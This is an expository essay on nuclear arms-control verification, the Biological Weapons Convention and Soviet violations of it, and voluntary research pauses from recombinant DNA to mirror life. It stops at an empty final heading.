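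The solution relied on a difference between the missiles: an SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 only one. Nuclear warheads emit neutrons, and three produce a different pattern from one. In the summer of 1989, an American team measured both types of missile at Soviet bases to establish a benchmark. Inspectors could then compare readings taken outside a canister with the benchmark to identify the missile inside without learning how its warhead worked. If the reading differed by more than 50 percent from what an SS-25 should give, the Soviet Union had to open the canister. Inspectors could also pick one canister at random to be opened.

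### Counting warheads under a cover

Baker observes that the two countries tried inspections on intermediate-range missiles before accepting them for long-range ones, where the stakes were higher. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in July 1991, built on the verification system of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. START allowed each side 6,000 warheads, many of them counted by agreed rules. Each missile counted as a set number of warheads for its type, and a bomber without long-range cruise missiles counted as one warhead however many bombs it could carry.

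New START, signed in 2010, set lower ceilings and counted the warheads actually on each missile. Every bomber still counted as one.

| Agreement | Limit for each side | Short-notice inspections a year |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Agreement, 1972 | Launchers frozen at existing numbers | None |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | No ground-launched missiles of 500–5,500 km range | 20 at first, fewer later |
| START, 1991 | 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers | 28 |
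| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers | 18 |

*Future Formats of Nuclear Arms Control* (Fella, Mayhew and Selezneva, 2025) notes that verification under New START was also narrower than under START. For example, there was no permanent monitoring at factories. But one visit could cover tasks that had needed two under START. The countries exchanged full data twice a year, gave every missile and bomber an identification number and notified each other when they moved one.

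During a New START inspection at a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors picked one missile, and the hosts covered its warheads before exposing its front end. The inspectors counted the covered objects and compared the total with the declared number. If the hosts said an object was not a warhead, the inspectors could test it for radiation. The inspectors never saw the shape of a warhead, which can reveal a good deal about its design. The method depended on the covers, however, and under START, American officials had complained that some Russian covers were bulky enough to make the count uncertain.

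To see how much cheating such a sample could catch, suppose a country has 400 missiles with one warhead each and secretly adds two more warheads to some of them. Inspectors examine ten randomly chosen missiles a year.

| Missiles altered | Extra warheads | Share of the 1,550 limit | Chance of detection in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16 | 1% | 18% |
| 80 | 160 | 10% | 89% |

Inspectors would probably miss a violation as small as 16 extra warheads, though satellites and spies might improve the odds of catching it. New START was acceptable anyway because that many extra warheads would have made almost no difference.

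### Why a little cheating changed little

Suppose each side has 1,550 warheads, 500 of them on submarines at sea, where an attacker cannot find them. If one side hides 160 extra warheads, the other can still retaliate with 500, enough to destroy the cheater's main cities, so the cheater has taken a political risk and gained hardly anything. Under an agreement to have no nuclear weapons at all, 160 hidden warheads, or even ten, would make the cheater the only nuclear power. This is one reason the order of steps mattered so much in the Baruch Plan, while Nixon and Brezhnev could accept verification by satellite.

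The same logic explains why both countries could accept a total ban on the missiles covered by the INF Treaty. They kept thousands of warheads on longer-range missiles, submarines and bombers, many of which could hit the same targets. A few hidden SS-20s would have added little to the Soviet Union's existing ability to strike western Europe.

An advantage of 160 might begin to matter, however, if the cheat also had a defence that could shoot down most of the 500 surviving warheads. The ABM Treaty limited such defences, which made the ceilings on missiles safer to accept. The United States left the treaty in 2002 and announced a much larger missile defence programme, Golden Dome, in 2025.

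Equal ceilings also helped, because neither government had to defend a treaty that gave its country the lower limit. The equality was always approximate. New START, for instance, did not cover shorter-range nuclear weapons, of which Russia has many more than the United States. But each side's total force was large enough to make such differences tolerable.

### Two accusations, two outcomes

Each treaty created a standing commission where the two governments could raise suspicions in private. The first, the Standing Consultative Commission, dealt with the 1972 agreements. In 1973 the United States noticed unusual new silos at Soviet missile bases. If they were for missiles, they broke the freeze. The Soviet delegates said the silos were protected launch-control centres, and further intelligence persuaded American officials that they were. Critics were less satisfied, and the Heritage Foundation's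 *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* lists the silos among the alleged Soviet violations.

The commission had much more trouble with a huge radar that American satellites found under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, in 1983. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory and facing outward, since a radar deep inland could help guide defensive missiles. This one was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced across thousands of kilometres of Soviet land. The Soviet government said it was for tracking objects in space.

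Years of talks in the Standing Consultative Commission did not resolve the dispute over the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk. In 1987 the Soviet government let a group of American congressmen tour the unfinished site. The United States refused to conclude START while the radar stood. In September 1989 the Soviet Union agreed to dismantle the radar, which had never operated. A month later its foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted to the Soviet parliament that the radar had violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

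The United States could wait six years because a radar of that size took years to build, and the Soviet Union would still have needed many interceptors to make use of it. By 1989 the Soviet leadership also wanted START more than the radar.

The INF Treaty ended after a dispute over a Russian missile. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned ground-launched cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. American intelligence officials said that Russia had first flown the missile well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for certain tests, and then flown it less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Neither set of tests looked like a violation by itself, but together they allowed Russia to develop a mobile missile with a banned range.

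Russia replied that the missile's maximum range was 480 kilometres and accused the United States of violating the treaty itself, including by placing missile-defence launchers in Romania that Russia said could fire cruise missiles. The treaty's Special Verification Commission met in 2016 and 2017 without resolving these disputes. In January 2019 Russia displayed the missile's canister and launcher to foreign officers, but the Americans stayed away because a static display cannot prove how far a missile flies. The United States gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019 and left the treaty that August, according to NTI's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet*.

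This dispute differed from Krasnoyarsk in two ways. The radar's location and direction were visible from space, so the facts were hard to deny, whereas outsiders cannot see the fuel and engines that determine a cruise missile's range. The INF inspections had also ended on schedule in 2001, and no others had replaced them. Fella and colleagues call the INF commission "ultimately ineffective" in dealing with non-compliance. That is fair, but a commission could do little when neither government badly wanted to save the treaty. The United States had its own reason to leave, because China had never joined and was building hundreds of the missiles that the United States had given up.

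Russia had deployed only around 100 of the disputed missiles by early 2019, according to press reports. They barely altered the nuclear balance because the existing arsenals were so large, but the treaty still collapsed. A violation that brings little military gain may still convince the other side that its partner will not keep its word.

Baker finds no known major failure in the inspection systems of the INF Treaty, START or New START, since monitors detected the few known attempts at serious violations. One of those attempts was Russia's 9M729 missile, and detecting it did not keep the INF Treaty from collapsing.

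### The end of New START

Inspections under New START stopped long before the treaty expired. Both countries suspended them in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and in November 2022 Russia postponed a meeting of the treaty's commission in Cairo, as UIAMP's *The Potential Extension of New START* recounts. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine. It stopped supplying data but said it would respect the treaty's limits. The State Department estimated in January 2026 that Russia had not significantly exceeded them, according to CBS News' *Last arms control treaty limiting U.S., Russian nuclear weapons expires*.

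New START allowed one five-year extension, which the two governments used in 2021. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the treaty's central limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump called this a good idea but never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. For the first time in more than half a century, no agreement capped the two largest nuclear arsenals.

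Since New START expired, the only remaining limit has been a conditional promise by Russia. Six days after the expiry, its foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that Russia would observe the old limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that an American official had meanwhile reminded other governments that the United States could bring stored warheads back into service. In July a Russian ambassador told RIA Novosti that the United States had not spoken of directly increasing its warheads but had confirmed that it was ready to draw on this reserve.

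The reserve makes the present restraint fragile. Many missiles on both sides could carry more warheads than they do, so either country could expand its force without building new missiles. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, warned the Senate in February that Russia could quickly pull ahead if Washington started such an expansion. The increase would be much larger than the small violations New START could tolerate, and without inspectors each side would find it harder to tell how many warheads the other had added.

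Unilateral promises have worked before. In 1991 and 1992 Washington and Moscow each announced that they would withdraw large numbers of shorter-range nuclear weapons, and each largely followed the other without a treaty. Fella and colleagues credit these steps with substantial cuts, but note that they came in the unusual period when the Cold War was ending. Lavikainen (2026), in *Expiration of New START*, advises treating Russia's current offer with suspicion, which would keep New START's numerical limits without its inspections. Albertson (2026), in *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn’t*, wants a treaty centred on inspections and shared information rather than numerical limits.

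Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, blames the lack of a successor mainly on the war in Ukraine and on American concern about China's growing arsenal. Trump wants China to join any new limits. Washington and Moscow are each estimated to have more than 5,000 warheads and China more than 600, according to WDEF's *Trump raised a potential nuclear deal between the U.S., Russia and China* (2026). A freeze at those levels would leave China permanently behind, and an equal ceiling near the American level would permit the build-up that Washington wants to prevent.

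China has long insisted that the two larger powers make deep cuts first. Before the Shenzhen summit in November, Trump said that the Chinese had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons if they halted their build-up, and that this was "a hard thing" for him. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points out that Xi Jinping's published remarks at the summit did not repeat this condition. He did not offer limits either.

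In February the Kremlin said that both sides saw a need to start new talks quickly (Fortune, 2026). By late September its spokesman complained that the talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026). The one-year period that Putin offered ends in February 2027.

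## The Biological Weapons Convention, a ban without inspections

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, a complete ban on biological weapons, in April 1972, about six weeks before Nixon and Brezhnev signed the two countries' first limits on missiles. The convention has no inspectors, and satellites cannot check compliance the way they can by counting missile silos. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three sponsors, secretly violated it on an enormous scale from the day it took effect in 1975 until at least 1992.

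### Why Nixon gave up the weapons

Biological weapons use living microbes or the toxins they make to spread disease. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned their use in war, along with the use of poison gas. But countries could still make and store them, and many governments joined only on condition that they could retaliate in kind. The United States began a biological weapons programme in 1943 and did not ratify the protocol until 1975.

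In 1969 Nixon's defence secretary, Melvin Laird, recommended an immediate review of the country's chemical and biological weapons, according to the summaries in the Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. After the review, Nixon announced on 25 November that the United States would destroy its biological weapons and limit its research to defences such as vaccines. He said, "Biological weapons have massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences."

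A case study summarised in the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *President Nixon’s Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (2013) attributes the decision to international, domestic, bureaucratic and personal factors. Military doubts probably did most to make it possible. Germs act slowly, depend on the weather and may infect the attacker's own side. The United States could also retaliate with nuclear weapons. "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em," Nixon said, according to his speechwriter William Safire. A cheap weapon of mass killing was worth more to poor countries than to a superpower, so the United States had an interest in discrediting it.

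Nixon also faced criticism at home. In March 1968 thousands of sheep had died near an Army nerve gas test site in Utah, and protesters objected to the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. Nixon's first instruction in the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) told officials to stop using the term "Chemical and Biological Warfare" and refer to the two separately, which allowed him to give up biological weapons and keep chemical ones.

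In 1969 Nixon renounced biological weapons without asking the Soviet Union for anything in return. The Baruch Plan had failed partly because neither side would go first, but this time the United States could go first because it hardly wanted the weapons it was giving up.

### A ban on purposes

The Soviet Union had insisted on banning chemical and biological weapons together, but in March 1971 it agreed to deal with biological weapons first. Members of the resulting convention promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire microbes or toxins of kinds and in amounts "that have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". They also promise not to make weapons to deliver such agents, and not to help anyone else get the agents or the weapons.

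Specialists call this rule the general purpose criterion. As Richard Guthrie explains in CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), it forbids everything relevant to the convention unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose. The rule therefore covers undiscovered pathogens. A list of forbidden microbes would have gone out of date and stopped vaccine makers from working on the worst diseases.

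A violation of the convention can look exactly like legal work. A vaccine laboratory can legally keep a flask of anthrax bacteria that would be illegal in a weapons laboratory. Inspectors could not track quantities as they do with plutonium, because microbes reproduce and a small legal sample can grow into a large illegal stock.

A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, which may start an investigation. All members promise to cooperate with an investigation, but any of the council's five permanent members can veto one, even of itself. An early British draft would have had the UN secretary-general look into alleged attacks without waiting for a vote, but the superpowers left this out.

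In October 2022, 47 years after the convention took effect, Russia became the first country to use the complaint procedure. It alleged that the United States was doing weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories. Only Russia and China voted for Russia's proposed inquiry. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members of the UN Security Council abstained.

### Biopreparat

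The Soviet Union joined the ban and expanded its weapons programme at the same time. In 1973 and 1974 its leaders set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation that made vaccines and other medicines. It did make some, but it also ran dozens of institutes and factories that developed weapons for the military from diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox. At its peak, Biopreparat alone employed an estimated 30,000 people, and the whole programme an estimated 60,000.

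Ken Alibek, who became deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's renunciation and had assumed the Americans were hiding a programme of their own. The United States had in fact stopped, but the treaty gave it no way to prove this.

On 2 April 1979 a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals, accidentally released anthrax spores into the air. At least 66 people died, and some accounts put the toll at around 100. The authorities blamed infected meat from the black market, which was plausible because people can catch anthrax from livestock. KGB officers took away the hospital's records.

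Émigrés brought reports to the West within months, and in March 1980 the United States asked Moscow for an explanation. In 1988 Soviet doctors were still presenting the meat story to American scientists. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had urged Nixon's government to renounce biological weapons, found it credible.

The evidence that could have settled the question was inside the Soviet Union. Two pathologists in the city, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had hidden tissue samples from the KGB, and the samples showed that victims had breathed in the spores. In 1992 Meselson took a team to the city and mapped where the victims had been on the day of the release. Most had been in a narrow strip extending about four kilometres downwind from the laboratory, and animals had died in villages farther along the same line.

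The first detailed account of the wider programme came from Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad and defected to Britain in October 1989, 14 years after the treaty took effect. The American and British governments raised the matter privately with Mikhail Gorbachev because they did not want to weaken him. In January 1991 their experts visited four Soviet sites, where their hosts kept them out of some rooms and offered innocent explanations for what they saw in others. The experts left with strong suspicions but no admission from their hosts.

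Alibek moved to the United States in 1992 and described the programme as a former senior official. That spring President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, acknowledged that the military had caused the outbreak and banned further weapons work. Russia declared to the United Nations that the programme had ended in March 1992. By then, the Soviet Union and then Russia had been violating the treaty for 17 years.

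Western intelligence agencies had suspected a violation for much of that time. American satellites photographed several of the sites, but they looked like pharmaceutical plants, and some of them partly were. Outsiders had no right to enter, and the Soviet Union would have vetoed a formal complaint. Until an insider talked, the Soviet government could answer each suspicion separately.

### The protocol that failed in 2001

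In 1986 the treaty's members agreed to send each other yearly reports on their laboratories and on unusual outbreaks of disease. For decades fewer than half did. In 1991 the members asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, whether verification was technically possible. The experts studied 21 measures, from reading scientific journals to monitoring inside factories. They concluded in 1993 that none would be enough alone but that some could help in combination.

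Talks on a binding protocol began in 1995. The negotiating text of the BWC Ad Hoc Group (1997) puts disputed wording in square brackets, including "verification" and "to the future Organization". By spring 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had a compromise of about 200 pages. It would have required each member to declare its biodefence programmes, its highest-security laboratories and its main vaccine plants, among other sites. A new organisation would have visited some of these at random and could have investigated a suspect site if its governing council approved.

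On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft and said that no redrafting would save it. His first reason was that it would not catch cheats. A government could hide a weapons programme at an undeclared site or clean up a declared one before visitors came, and finding nothing would then falsely reassure other members. European governments replied that nobody had promised certainty, and that the protocol would have made cheating harder and given members a legal right to ask questions. Biopreparat would have had to declare its larger sites or violate the protocol by concealing them. Critics added that American negotiators had themselves spent years narrowing the visits they now called weak.

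Mahley's second reason was that visitors would learn commercial and biodefence secrets. Supporters answered that owners could cover sensitive equipment, and that the chemical industry had coped with inspectors since 1997. The objection was harder to answer for biodefence. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed secret American projects that imitated an attacker's work to study it. Officials called the projects defensive, and they may well have been, but under a purpose test an inspector would have had to either take the officials' word or learn much more about the work.

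The United States also feared that the protocol would weaken its export controls, which Iran and others wanted to loosen. That December it proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the treaty's review conference adjourned without agreement.

Iraq's biological programme supports part of each side's argument. UN inspectors there had far wider powers than the protocol would have given anyone, but they still needed four years to make Iraq admit, in July 1995, that it had produced biological agents for weapons. They succeeded largely through paperwork, which showed that Iraq had imported tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, much more than its hospitals needed. Iraq could not account for them. So inspectors can uncover a biological programme if they can demand records and follow them up, but Iraq accepted that degree of access only after losing a war.

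### The chemical treaty has inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 also defines its ban by purpose, but it adds lists of dangerous chemicals that members must declare. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an international body in The Hague, checks these declarations.

| | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1975 | 1997 |
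| Declarations | Expected every year, often missing | Compulsory |
| Routine inspections | None | Weapons sites and chemical plants |
| Inspection on suspicion | Only through the Security Council | Any site, at one member's request |
| Permanent staff | 4 | About 500 |

Chemical weapons are easier to check than biological ones because an army needs tonnes of them, their ingredients are often distinctive, and they do not reproduce. OPCW inspectors confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes in total. The United States destroyed the last of these weapons in July 2023.

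The Chemical Weapons Convention's strongest tool is the challenge inspection. Any member can request an inspection of a site in another member's territory at short notice. The accused government cannot refuse, and the OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. No member has requested one in the treaty's 29 years. An accuser whose inspectors find nothing looks foolish and invites a challenge in return, and the accused has several days to hide evidence before the inspectors get inside. The possibility of an inspection may have deterred some violations, but governments have evidently found the political risk of requesting one too high.

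Inspectors have not prevented violations of the Chemical Weapons Convention either. Syria joined in 2013, handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and went on gassing its own people. In a statement to a UN committee, the United States (2025) accused Russia of repeatedly using the choking agent chloropicrin in Ukraine, Sudan of using chemical weapons in 2024, and Iran of developing them. But OPCW investigators have established some of the facts. They identified Syrian air force units behind several attacks, and they found riot control agents, which the treaty forbids as a method of warfare, in munitions from the front in Ukraine. The UN secretary-general can send a team to investigate an alleged biological attack, but he has to borrow the experts, and nobody has the job of checking laboratories in peacetime.

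### Four years of talks about verification

In December 2022, a review conference put verification back on the biological treaty's agenda by setting up a working group to strengthen the convention. The group works by consensus and was given 60 days of meetings over four years. In the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), its chairman proposed that members set up a second working group to develop "concrete compliance and verification measures", which could include compulsory declarations, visits, investigations and perhaps a permanent organisation. The second group would report to a review conference due in 2032, sixty years after the treaty was signed.

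The first group missed its target of finishing in 2025. By the end of August 2026, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 percent of the text, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). That figure overstates the progress, because no part of the text is final until everyone accepts all of it.

The remaining disputes are old. Some countries that import biotechnology want to be able to challenge a refusal to sell it to them, while exporters want to keep that decision to themselves. Delegates also disagree about whether members should be able to make decisions at a yearly meeting or have to wait for the conference held every five years.

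The United States wanted verification to cover only the ban itself and the duty to destroy stocks, while others wanted to include the promise to share technology for peaceful use. A Dutch diplomat partly resolved the dispute in August. According to a United Nations transcript, delegates accepted his proposal that the next group discuss forbidden activities, agents and equipment, in the same order as the treaty's first article. Delegates have still not settled whether any measures would be legally binding.

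The group's last session opened on 7 December 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026), UN secretary-general António Guterres reminded delegates that the convention provides no way to verify compliance. The Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference warned in August that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding".

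### The American proposal to use AI

On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention by pioneering "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This surprised specialists because the United States had resisted talks on verification since 2001. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) notes that Russia called the idea "brilliant". The article urges diplomats to use the political opening and worry less about the technical details.

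The administration published no plan and first explained the proposal publicly at a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December. The flyer, the United States' *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" as the first question for discussion. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, suggested that AI could help governments fill in their yearly reports, flag worrying research and watch supply chains. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a post on a disarmament blog by a veteran of 29 years of these meetings, points out that he mentioned verification again only in his last paragraph, without linking it to AI. The United States held a second event with Germany in August 2026. Its programme, published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, distinguished practical near-term uses from "longer-term opportunities" that require better models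 and more data.

The main weakness of using AI to verify compliance is the shortage of data. Software could compare a country's imports, publications and declarations much faster than the inspectors in Iraq did, and might reveal a mismatch like the one they found. But the convention does not require members to supply those records, and a government running a secret programme would withhold or falsify them. Someone would still have to visit the site and judge what the work was for. Fluegel reports that specialists disagree about how useful AI would be, but none of them expects it to solve the verification problem by itself.

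### What the ban has achieved anyway

Biological weapons have not become widespread, though commentators have feared for fifty years that they would. Guthrie, in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), gives the convention a major part of the credit. It had 189 members by May 2025, according to CBW Events, and no government openly claims a right to these weapons. Even the Soviet Union, which could have left the treaty on three months' notice, hid its programme behind vaccine factories instead, evidently because it thought open possession would harm its interests.

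It is difficult to tell how much of this the treaty caused. Most governments had the same military reasons as Nixon to do without biological weapons, and would have had them without the convention. The norm has probably mattered most to countries with a mild interest in the weapons, which would have had to break a promise to pursue them. It did not stop the one government that strongly wanted them and could hide them.

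The lack of inspections also hurts governments that comply, because they cannot prove it. In February 2003 the United States told the Security Council that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories, relying mainly on a defector who later admitted he had lied. Since 2021 the American government has stated in its yearly compliance reports that Russia has an offensive programme, which Russia denies. Under a 1992 agreement American and British experts visited some of Russia's civilian sites, but Russia never let them into its military laboratories.

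The Soviet violation did less strategic harm than its size suggests, because the United States had never relied on biological weapons to deter an attack. It could retaliate with nuclear weapons whether or not it knew about Biopreparat. The convention therefore survived 17 years of cheating for much the same reason that New START could have survived a few hidden warheads. If a secret Soviet lead in biological weapons had been enough to defeat the United States, Pasechnik's warning would have come too late, because he gave it 14 years after the convention took effect.

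## Pauses called by scientists, from recombinant DNA to mirror life

Governments negotiated the nuclear and biological treaties, but biologists have also paused some of their own work without a government order. In July 1974 a group of American scientists asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms. Seven months later they agreed on precautions that let most of the work go ahead. Since December 2024 another group has asked that nobody ever create mirror life, which nobody can make yet. It would consist of organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in all known living things.

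### The worry about a gut bacterium

By 1973 biologists could cut DNA with enzymes, join pieces from two species and put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that copies the new DNA as it multiplies. *E. coli* lives in the human gut and can pass genes to other bacteria, including some that cause disease. According to The Scientist's *Another Asilomar?*, one fear was that an altered strain might transmit cancer.

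Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*. The virus causes tumours in hamsters, and he shelved the experiment in 1971 after a colleague objected. Two years later, scientists at a conference on nucleic acids heard how easy such experiments had become and asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers. The Academy turned to Berg, who met with seven other scientists in April 1974 to decide what to do.

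### What the Berg letter asked

*Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), an open letter published in *Science* on 26 July 1974, asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins when their strain did not already have it. This included combinations of resistance that did not exist in nature. The second would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria.

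Berg's group asked scientists to weigh carefully any experiments that joined other animal DNA to bacterial DNA, but did not ask them to stop. The pause covered only part of the field and would last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to stop the new molecules from spreading. The group also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early in 1975.

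The eleven signatories admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", since hardly anyone had done the experiments that would measure it. But they were hard to dismiss as outsiders, because they included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the technique and had as much to lose from a delay as anyone.

Many scientists protested, but the pause was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Nobody inspected laboratories, so this can only mean that no violation came to light.

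### Matching the precautions to the danger

About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, to decide whether to end the pause. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted to lift the pause without new rules. Lawyers and journalists also attended, and the lawyers warned the scientists that they could be liable if an experiment made someone ill. By the end, nearly everyone accepted that containment should be part of the design of every experiment.

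*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment, matched to the estimated risk.

| Risk | Example of an experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Lab coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from microbes that do not normally exchange genes | Restricted access, safety cabinets, no pipetting by mouth |
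| Moderate | Putting DNA from animal viruses or mammals into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure kept below that outside, weakened bacteria |
| High | Making an organism that could cause severe disease or ecological damage | Air locks, showers on leaving, treated exhaust air, rigorously tested weakened bacteria |

Agreement became possible when geneticists at Asilomar realised that they could breed weakened strains of *E. coli* that would die outside the laboratory. Under the standard NIH later adopted for such strains, no more than one cell in 100 million should be able to keep the new DNA going in conditions like those outside. A litre of dense culture holds roughly a trillion bacteria, so if all of it spilled, only about 10,000 would survive. Building the first such strain took well over a year, much longer than supporters of the idea at the meeting had expected.

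The rules still barred scientists from copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes, copying the genes for toxins, or growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product. But scientists could now work with animal viruses, and even with antibiotic resistance, under the right containment. Berg and colleagues wanted the rules to be strictest at the start and to change as knowledge improved.

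NIH issued its guidelines on 23 June 1976. They followed the Asilomar scheme but were stricter in places, and they required universities to set up committees to review the work. Scientists who ignored the guidelines could lose federal funding. The guidelines did not bind private companies, though many said they would comply. As scientists gained experience and the feared accidents did not happen, NIH relaxed the rules, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments. Watson came to regret signing the letter.

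### Why scientists kept to it

The pause covered only two types of experiment, and scientists knew that a meeting to reconsider it would take place within months. Few laboratories had the skills and materials for these experiments, most of the leading scientists knew one another, and most depended on public grants.

Academic biologists also had little reason to break the pause secretly, because they would have gained almost nothing without publishing their results, and publishing would have exposed the breach. A company or an army, by contrast, can benefit from work it never publishes.

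Scientists faced little commercial pressure in 1974. In 1975 Berg and colleagues could still write that recombinant DNA had no practical application. But Stanford had applied for a patent on the technique in November 1974, in the middle of the pause, and Boyer co-founded the company Genentech in April 1976. In 1977 a university team in San Francisco, racing to copy the rat gene for insulin, used a piece of bacterial DNA that NIH had not yet approved. The timing of the pause was lucky, because a few years later commercial competition would have made a voluntary halt much harder to sustain. The 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development addressed companies that already sold their systems.

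### Public policy made in private

The organisers of Asilomar kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda, and critics have objected to this ever since. Berg replied that the omission was deliberate because the meeting was short, the safety of current experiments was urgent, and the genetic engineering of people was still remote. A wider agenda might well have produced no agreement.

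This reply works better for ethics than for weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect a month after Asilomar, but the Soviet government, whose scientists attended the meeting, was secretly building up Biopreparat, which set out to make antibiotic-resistant disease bacteria. Berg and his colleagues had named experiments of that kind in their letter. The pause restrained scientists who published their work but could not have restrained a secret military programme.

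Critics also suspected that scientists had regulated themselves to avoid outside regulation. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that they "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." Congress considered more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, but biologists lobbied hard against them and none became law. Defenders answered that the scientists had raised the alarm themselves and had let journalists watch them argue. They also thought that NIH could loosen its guidelines in response to new evidence far more easily than Congress could amend a statute, and the later relaxation of the guidelines supports them.

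Both accounts are probably true. Biologists were worried about safety and also wanted to keep control of their work. This left people living near the laboratories with no say in how much risk to accept. In July 1976, two weeks after NIH issued its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own halt on the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT. A review board of local citizens studied the subject for months and then let the work proceed with a few extra precautions.

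### An organism that nobody has built

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life makes its DNA from right-handed building blocks and its proteins from left-handed ones. Chemists can make some of the opposite versions, which are useful in medicine because the body's enzymes can hardly break them down. The Institut Pasteur names two such drugs already on sale. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of these opposite versions. Evolution could not produce one from existing life, so someone would have to build it.

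In December 2024, a group of 38 scientists urged that nobody create mirror bacteria. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) summarised a 299-page technical report. The signatories worked in several countries, including the United States, China, India and Britain, and in fields from immunology to ecology. Two of them, Jack Szostak and Gregory Winter, were Nobel laureates. Some had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves, and most had at first doubted that the danger was serious.

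The group argued that immune systems in people, animals and plants might fail to respond properly to a mirror bacterium, because living things recognise one another by the shape of their molecules. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might not eat it. It could therefore spread like an invasive species. The group could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

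The scientists who warned about mirror life also rejected the solution that had ended the 1974 pause, which was to use organisms too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Scientists could make a mirror bacterium that depends on a laboratory nutrient, but accidents and evolution can defeat such safeguards, and anyone who had the weakened bacterium could remove them fairly easily. They concluded that a lasting prohibition had to be in place before the first mirror organism existed.

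Adamala and colleagues recommended that institutions not permit research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, that funders refuse to pay for it, and that governments consider controls on the few components closest to a complete cell. They wanted research on individual mirror molecules to continue, along with most of the work on building ordinary cells from scratch. Their recommendations could be revised if compelling evidence showed that the danger was smaller than they feared.

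### What researchers object to

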